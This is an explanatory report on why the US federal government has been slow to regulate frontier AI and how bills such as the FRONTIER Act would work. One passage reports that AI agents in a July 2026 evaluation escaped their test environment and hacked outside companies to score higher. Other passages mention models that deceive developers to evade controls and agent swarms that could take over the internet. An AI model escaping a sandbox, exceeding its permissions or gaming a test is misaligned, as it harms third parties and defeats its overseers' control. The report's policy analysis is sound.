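# Why governments have been slow to regulate frontier AI, and how distrust of AI developers affects support for oversight

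## What was warned and what governments have done

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems that companies build on them. These models can write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A small number of companies, most of them American, train such models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google develops its models largely through its research arm Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI train models of their own. People in the field call these companies AI developers, or labs.

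Since 2023, many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that the technology could cause severe harm, including human extinction. The United States still has no binding federal law on the safety of frontier models. As of 4 December 2026, lawmakers in Washington had not yet reached a clear consensus on what such a law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

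Binding regulation means rules set in law, with a penalty for breaking them. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no authority can enforce. Oversight means that someone outside the company, whether a public agency or an independent auditor, checks what developers do. It can be based on a law or a promise. Preemption occurs when a federal rule cancels or blocks state laws on the same matter. This matters now in the United States because several states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has not.

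### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's list of prominent signers includes three DeepMind researchers but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

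The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. They also asked developers to work with policymakers to create regulators dedicated to AI, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, set up a system of audits and certification, establish liability for harm that AI causes, and secure public money for safety research. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important at some point, and the signers replied that this point had arrived.

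Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. His third proposal was to require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

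He told another senator that a licensing threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to write into law, but that he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He said smaller companies and open-source projects should be exempt. He also said the scheme was meant for models that might come later, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), rather than for the models of 2023. Although the request was bold, it would therefore have had little immediate effect on OpenAI. The industry did not agree on this approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same senators that she did not think a new agency was needed, and that the rules should govern particular uses of AI.

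Two weeks later, on 30 May, the heads of the three leading labs signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Executives of Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement contains no request to any government. That probably helps explain why company heads who had not signed the pause letter signed this one, since they could agree that the risk was grave without agreeing to any particular rule about it.

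By May 2025 Altman's message to Congress had changed. He again told senators that regulation had a place, but Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency. Campaigners outside the companies asked for stricter limits than before. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. According to the Center for AI Safety, the letter received more than 50,000 signatures.

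### The warnings of 2026

An accident in July 2026 reopened the matter for the companies. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when its AI agents, programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions, broke out of the closed test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in an effort to score higher on the test. OpenAI said that it had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during similar tests. Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster development, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

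On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. Senior staff also signed, including Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

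They worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone, because its competitors will keep going. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development, meaning ways to measure how fast AI is advancing, to slow it if necessary, and to check that others are slowing too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The statement asked for considerably less than the 2023 letter did, and many of its signers held far more senior positions in the labs than those who had backed that letter.

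In a letter dated 4 September and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". They directly urged the labs to coordinate on the pace of development until work on safety catches up.

Amodei's own plan followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might within six to twelve months be able to take over much of the internet. He then proposed three steps, each with a part for governments:

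- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of such agreement are legally difficult, he wrote, and need government support.
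- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This complicates counting the years of delay from March 2023, since one of the most prominent people now asking for a slowdown thinks the original request came too early. But he supported regulation throughout, and a pause is only one of the measures governments might have enacted.

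Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Two days later, President Donald Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The statute would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected halting development as neither feasible nor desirable.

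### The record of governments

Public authorities did a good deal over the same period, and much of it has no legal force over developers.

| Date | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government | Executive order |
| 15 November 2023 | Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduce an AI accountability bill, S.3312, which does not become law | None |
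| 1 August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force; duties for developers of general-purpose models start a year later | Binding law |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill | None |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Executive order |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | States stay free to legislate |
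| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower frontier safety law | Binding state law |
| December 2025 | Trump directs federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws | Executive order |
| June 2026 | Trump asks developers to submit new models for federal review before release | Executive order, voluntary for developers |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | None so far |
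| By September 2026 | New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws | Binding state law |
| September 2026 | Trump and the heads of leading AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |
| 4 December 2026 | Congress still has several frontier safety bills and drafts before it, and has passed none | None |

### What "inaction" means

Congress has passed no statute that places safety duties on frontier model developers and penalises those who break them. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview dated 18 November from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still describes such duties as proposals. It is accurate to say that governments have failed to act in this specific sense, but broader versions of that claim are wrong.

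Congress has taken some action on AI. Its 2026 defence bill includes provisions on how the military and the intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) note in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. American developers also face binding safety rules under frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and under the EU's act, which applies to any company that offers its models in Europe. But Congress is considering preempting the state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House package would replace all three with a federal regime. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a rewrite that would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. A federal statute could therefore add to existing oversight or displace some of it, depending on the preemption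 clause, which lawmakers have not settled.

The executive branch has also shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The government had intervened, but not through safety regulation in the ordinary sense. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that policy experts objected to them as ad hoc. Other developers could learn that the government might intervene, but not what they would have to do to satisfy it.

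Two of the three measures Altman requested in 2023 are now in federal policy in some form. The June order provides for federal review before release, for developers who choose to take part. The September accord includes outside auditors, and the Associated Press describes it as voluntary, though open to later regulation. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier models, which was his third request. The response falls short of the warnings mainly in enforcement, because developers face no legal penalty for ignoring the review or the audits.

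The remaining questions are why Congress has not passed such a law in the three and a half years since Altman asked for one, although three states and the European Union have, and how distrust of AI developers affects public support for oversight. Distrust might raise support, because people want someone to check on companies they do not believe. It might also lower support, if people suspect that rules the companies request will serve the companies, or if they trust the government no more than the companies it would oversee.

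## The case that governments are holding back on purpose

Congress may have chosen not to pass a frontier safety law because the people who lead the federal government think such a law would do more harm than good. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have publicly defended this position, and analysts at market-oriented think tanks support parts of it. Defenders argue that slowing American developers would hand the lead to China, and that AI investment supports growth and the stock market. They also argue that rules written before anyone understands the harms will be wrong and hard to undo, and that existing law and the companies' own efforts are enough.

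### How restraint became policy

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and did not issue a fuller order of his own for more than 16 months, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). In the meantime, the main fight was over whether states could regulate AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Almost every senator therefore refused to block state regulation while Congress had nothing to replace it with. The vote does not show that senators wanted a federal safety law, because they were not voting on one.

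Trump then used his own powers, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. In it he wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous of those laws and to withhold part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme from states that have them. He also told his advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

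An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told a panel in May 2026 that Congress holds the authority to preempt state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). On 20 March, the White House (2026) had already released a four-page framework for legislation. The administration asked Congress to create no new federal body to write AI rules and to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". It also wanted to bar states from regulating AI development. For frontier models, it asked that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for the dangers. It did not propose requiring developers to test their models or report incidents.

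In a statement that day, Johnson and four other House Republican leaders welcomed the framework as a way to "beat China" (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). Days later, Johnson told a technology forum that America would win the AI race if government "resists the siren song of control" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*).

The policy nearly changed in May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in computer security. The White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on 6 May that models should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*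 (2026)). Other officials preferred to make review a condition of government contracts, sources told The Daily Signal for *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was milder than Hassett's version. It would have let companies choose whether to give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. Trump said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. The Washington Times (2026) notes that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly spoken with him first.

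On 2 June Trump signed the voluntary review order now in force, which Axios described as a narrowed version in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests to decide which models count as frontier models, but the government gains no power to license them. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies could still come to feel obliged to accept the review windows and the special status for "trusted partners".

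The May episode is probably the best evidence that the restraint is deliberate. Trump had a specific and fairly mild proposal in front of him, one of his senior advisers had publicly argued for something stronger, and he gave a reason for holding the proposal back.

### The race with China

Defenders of holding back most often cite competition with China. Their strongest argument is that the country with the best AI will gain a large economic and military advantage, and that Chinese developers will not slow down just because American developers do. A rule that slowed only American developers would then let China take the lead without making the world safer. Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September 2026 that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). The next day, Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI,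 WINS!" and added that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way (The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026)).

This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, and Amodei, who also rejects a halt, accepts part of it. But the objection does not apply to most of what Congress is considering. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act would require audits and assessments scaled to companies' revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development only if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Johnson sometimes draws this distinction. In late September he told Fox Business that to "hyper-regulate" would lose the race, but also that "we need some oversight" and transparency (KSL's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance*).

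Whether light rules would measurably slow a developer depends on the rule. Companies file incident reports after the event, so reporting takes staff time but delays nothing else. Auditors can examine a company's controls while training continues. A review before release, however, does delay the product. An academic named Booth told Fortune that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea", but that it could come at "a potential very large cost to innovation and speed of development" (Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026)). But even a 90-day wait would mostly delay sales, because the developer could keep using the model internally and could start training the next one.

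Neither Booth nor Johnson gave a figure for the delay, and a confident claim in either direction would need one. Some indirect evidence suggests that audits are affordable. In September the heads of six large AI companies promised outside audits of their safety controls "regardless of whether this is required". If they keep that promise, they will bear most of the cost anyway, and a law would mainly add a penalty for skipping the audits. Audits might burden small companies more, which is a reason to scale the duties by company size.

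The size of the American lead is also less clear than the argument requires. Trump has said that the United States leads every other country "by a lot", while Johnson has warned that China would overtake it, and neither gave the lead in months. If Trump is right, American developers can spend a few weeks on checks and stay ahead. If the lead is only a few weeks, a 90-day hold is a real risk, though filing an incident report would still not be.

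A precise figure for the gap would not settle the matter either. Comparing the best American and Chinese models on the same tests shows how far apart those models are on that day, but not how much of the gap a given rule would close or how capable each side's unreleased models are. It also doesn't show whether Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American work. If they do, slowing American developers would slow Chinese developers too. The lead also depends on other things that Washington controls, above all the export of advanced chips. Lawmakers who worry about the race could tighten export controls and require audits at the same time.

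### Growth and the stock market

Trump calls AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and has told critics, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" The Associated Press reports that he regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market. In Executive Order 14365 he credited the removal of federal barriers with "trillions of dollars of investments". The economic reasoning is that companies are building data centres now because they expect much better models later. If investors came to expect slower progress, the companies would order fewer chips and less construction, which would hurt workers and people whose savings are in shares.

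This worry gained some support on the morning of Monday 14 September, when stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei called for a slower pace. AP attributed the fall to the prospect that a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and building materials. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors were reacting to a call for slower development, not to a proposal for audits or incident reports, which would leave most building plans unchanged.

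Trump's own example does little to support his argument. He complained in his posts that Google wants to build a huge plant in Finland because permits are too hard to get in the United States. But Congress could make construction permits easier to get and still add safety rules for models. Finland is also in the European Union, whose AI Act evidently did not deter Google, although the location of a data centre does not affect whether the act applies.

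A full account of growth would also subtract the cost of accidents. Amodei put the possible damage from a more capable swarm of agents at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. His figure is a guess, since no such event has happened, but investors would be unlikely to ignore one.

Critics have pointed out that Trump has a personal financial interest in the AI industry's success. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his financial disclosures for 2026 include millions of dollars in purchases of shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. His investments have no bearing on whether he is right about growth.

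### Rules written too early

Johnson argued against early rules at the White House on 29 September. In 2024, a Senate group had issued a 31-page statement in May, and a House task force that Johnson set up in February had published its principles and ideas for legislation in December. He said much of this was now "rendered obsolete because the frontier labs are so far in front" (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). A statute based on those ideas might now be aimed at the wrong dangers. Congress would need a new majority to correct it, and companies would already have built their products around it.

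Market-oriented analysts also worry about rules that differ from state to state. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the May panel that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation "at a time that's very critical to its development". Trump argued in the December order that such a patchwork is hardest on start-ups. His example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers. But that law deals with bias, so we could infer little from a flaw in it about a rule for frontier safety. The patchwork argument also gives Congress a reason to pass a single federal law. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another market-oriented group, told the same panel that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because the states keep passing laws.

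The more general point about ignorance is a strong argument against detailed technical rules. A law that fixed a list of tests in 2024 would look dated now. Legislators usually avoid this problem by writing a general duty into the statute and letting a regulator update the details, but in March the White House asked Congress not to create any new body that could do this. Existing agencies could do it if Congress gave them the authority and staff. A law could also expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it, which would address much of the concern that mistakes are hard to undo.

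Some rules would also help officials learn what they don't know. They could learn what has gone wrong from incident reports and which safeguards work from audits. Without these, lawmakers depend largely on what companies decide to disclose. Waiting may make the problem worse. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because their behavior is harder to understand. Lack of knowledge is therefore a much better reason to be cautious about what a law should contain than to have no law.

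### Existing law and self-policing

Trump also denies that existing law leaves a gap. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September. He is right that the government has power, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed, but those controls set no standard for other developers to follow. Criminal law acts mostly after the damage and generally punishes people who meant to do wrong, so it is poorly suited to AI agents that attack another company on their own in pursuit of a test score. Johnson has conceded some of this. He sees a role for the Justice Department "if things go awry", but wants transparency and oversight before then.

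Johnson looks to the companies for prevention. He told CNN that they have a "corporate responsibility" to make safe products, and said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology (Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Sacks said that the major labs should pace development on their own. The companies know their models better than any official, and they can change their practices faster than Congress can pass a bill. But Sacks's proposal does not address the reason the labs' own employees had asked for government help, which is that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

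On the morning of 29 September Johnson said of the guardrails under discussion, "I hope it's voluntary" (Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026)). Later that day Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company promises to do the following:

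- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

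The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI. OpenAI also signed, but accounts differ on who signed for it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names its president, Greg Brockman, while the Associated Press later named Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

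Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no penalty for a company that breaks it. The signatories did not agree on a single testing method, and the government appoints no auditor (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own, who reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord is more than most of the companies had promised together before, and its clause on hacking is plainly a response to the July incidents. An outsider would still have trouble finding out whether a company had kept its promises.

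How the text came about is less certain. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, relied on one unnamed source, who said that Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact during the state dinner for Xi the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which retells Gold's account, adds that Zuckerberg discussed worries about regulation with Johnson, who sat next to him, and later sent a draft to other executives, while Huang helped recruit companies. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that he drafted the accord. Zuckerberg has publicly called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. He reportedly started the effort and circulated a draft, but nobody has shown on the record that he wrote the final text.

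If that account is right, the accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week. By then, the FRONTIER Act had been before the House for two months. Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments, and would be a good reason to use them as a stopgap while Congress writes a law.

### How much of the delay was a choice

Deliberate restraint explains the White House's conduct since January 2025 quite well, but it explains Congress's less well. Congress also passed no frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024 under Biden, who did not favor such restraint, and the Senate later voted 99 to 1 against Trump's position on state AI laws.

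Even Johnson attributes the delay partly to the lack of an agreed solution. On NBC on 13 September he said he would call members back and hold a vote on AI regulation "if we had a solution". At the White House he said consensus in Congress had been "elusive", and that the industry had struggled to agree as well. This may partly be a polite way of declining to act, because a speaker has a great deal of control over which bills reach a vote. But the lack of consensus is real, even among lawmakers who want a law.

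## The case that legislatures cannot keep up

Some members of Congress have wanted a frontier safety law for years, but Congress has not passed one. One explanation is that a bill has to survive too many stages, each stage takes too long, and too few members understand the technology well enough to write the rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bill, told Saxena that lawmaking is "a frustratingly slow process".

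### Why law lags behind technology

A veto point is a stage of lawmaking at which one person, committee or chamber can stop a bill. The political scientist Ellen Immergut used the idea in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) to explain why Sweden built a much larger public health system than Switzerland, although doctors in both countries opposed such a system. Swiss opponents could force a referendum, and the threat alone won them concessions. In Sweden, a cabinet with a majority in parliament could pass a bill despite the doctors' opposition.

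Opponents of a bill in the U.S. Congress can block it by winning at any one of many stages. The bill must usually get through at least one committee in each chamber, win a place on the floor schedule, pass both chambers in identical form and receive the president's signature. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He blamed the gap partly on statutes, which legislators tend to write as if the world will not change. He also thought that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to adjust.

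David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and advised making decisions that people can reverse cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

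Waiting for better evidence, which Speaker Johnson's argument about obsolete rules would support, therefore has drawbacks too. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained to Saxena that Congress was again waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media.

### One draft becomes eleven bills

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety rules for frontier models filled only part of it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office also lists science teaching, job forecasts, penalties for AI-assisted fraud and a study of liquid cooling.

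The House sends a bill to every committee with authority over part of it, and Saxena reports that this draft was so broad it would have gone to as many as eight. To avoid this, the drafters split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. In July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but by 17 September none of them had reached the House floor.

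Splitting a bill leaves members with less to trade. In a broad package, a member who cares mainly about job training may accept safety rules in return for it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, guesses that the draft's other sections were there partly for such bargaining. Obernolte seems to have seen the problem, because he told Saxena that the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

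The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The same commentary calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred even this slimmed-down bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and, for a period the Speaker would set, Science. In September Obernolte hoped that Energy and Commerce would hold a hearing in November.

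### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

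Larger companies would have more duties:

- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must register with the government, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire a verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed, which reports to the department at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies fall into this group.

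The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, while the licensed verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. A model passes only if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would fail a less useful one. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control.

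The commerce secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, renewable only if the secretary makes a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other breaches would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

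The bill would also make this clear power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as critics feared it had improvised doing in June.

The July bill differs from the June draft in ways that matter to different supporters:

| | June draft | July bill |
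|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in revenue | Revenue and AI spending, with a higher tier for the biggest companies |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Licensed verifiers | For all large developers | For very large developers only |
| Emergency orders against a model | None | By the commerce secretary |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
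| Office in charge | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year authorised for three years | A new under secretary of commerce, with no money appropriated |
| State laws blocked | Those specifically regulating AI model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| End date for blocking state laws | After three years | None |

### Can a statute keep pace?

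The bill addresses part of the pacing problem by leaving technical detail out of the statute. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, points out that it does not write a single testing method into law. Verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and they would lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. The under secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year. Collingridge recommended this kind of correctable rule.

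The computing threshold is less adaptable because the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall below 10^26 operations, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. The Canary Institute plans to ask the sponsors to reverse this rule.

The law would also take time to implement. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in mid-December 2026 and the department issued a licence on the day its rules were due, companies would have until mid-2028. Verification would come too late for the swarm of agents that Amodei thought possible by September 2027. However, incident reporting could begin within about half a year, and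 the bill sets no waiting period for emergency orders.

Much would then depend on an office that the bill does little to set up. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the under secretary's duties, which include writing several sets of regulations, licensing verifiers, reviewing thresholds and reading every incident report. The June draft would have let its chosen agency pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, but the July bill drops both that provision and the funding. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the new office could not issue subpoenas, so it could not compel further answers after receiving an accident report.

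Lack of expertise is a difficulty in Congress too. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, and the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls him "that rarest of birds", a legislator who understands science. Congress once had its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. Still, two members and their staff produced a detailed draft and then fixed several of its faults in seven weeks. A shortage of experts probably explains weak oversight after a law passes better than it explains the absence of a bill.

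### The fight over state laws

Preemption divides people who otherwise want regulation more than any other part of the bill, but it also makes a deal between the parties possible. Companies and many Republicans want one national standard and may accept audits and penalties to get it. Many Democrats, unions and safety groups want the audits and penalties but don't want to give up existing state laws to get them.

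The second *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office acknowledges that the July bill is aimed at the three existing state frontier safety laws. The bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as consumer protection.

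Some Democrats share Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one of them, Rep. Scott Peters, a sponsor, who wants Congress to act "before this technology outruns us". Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

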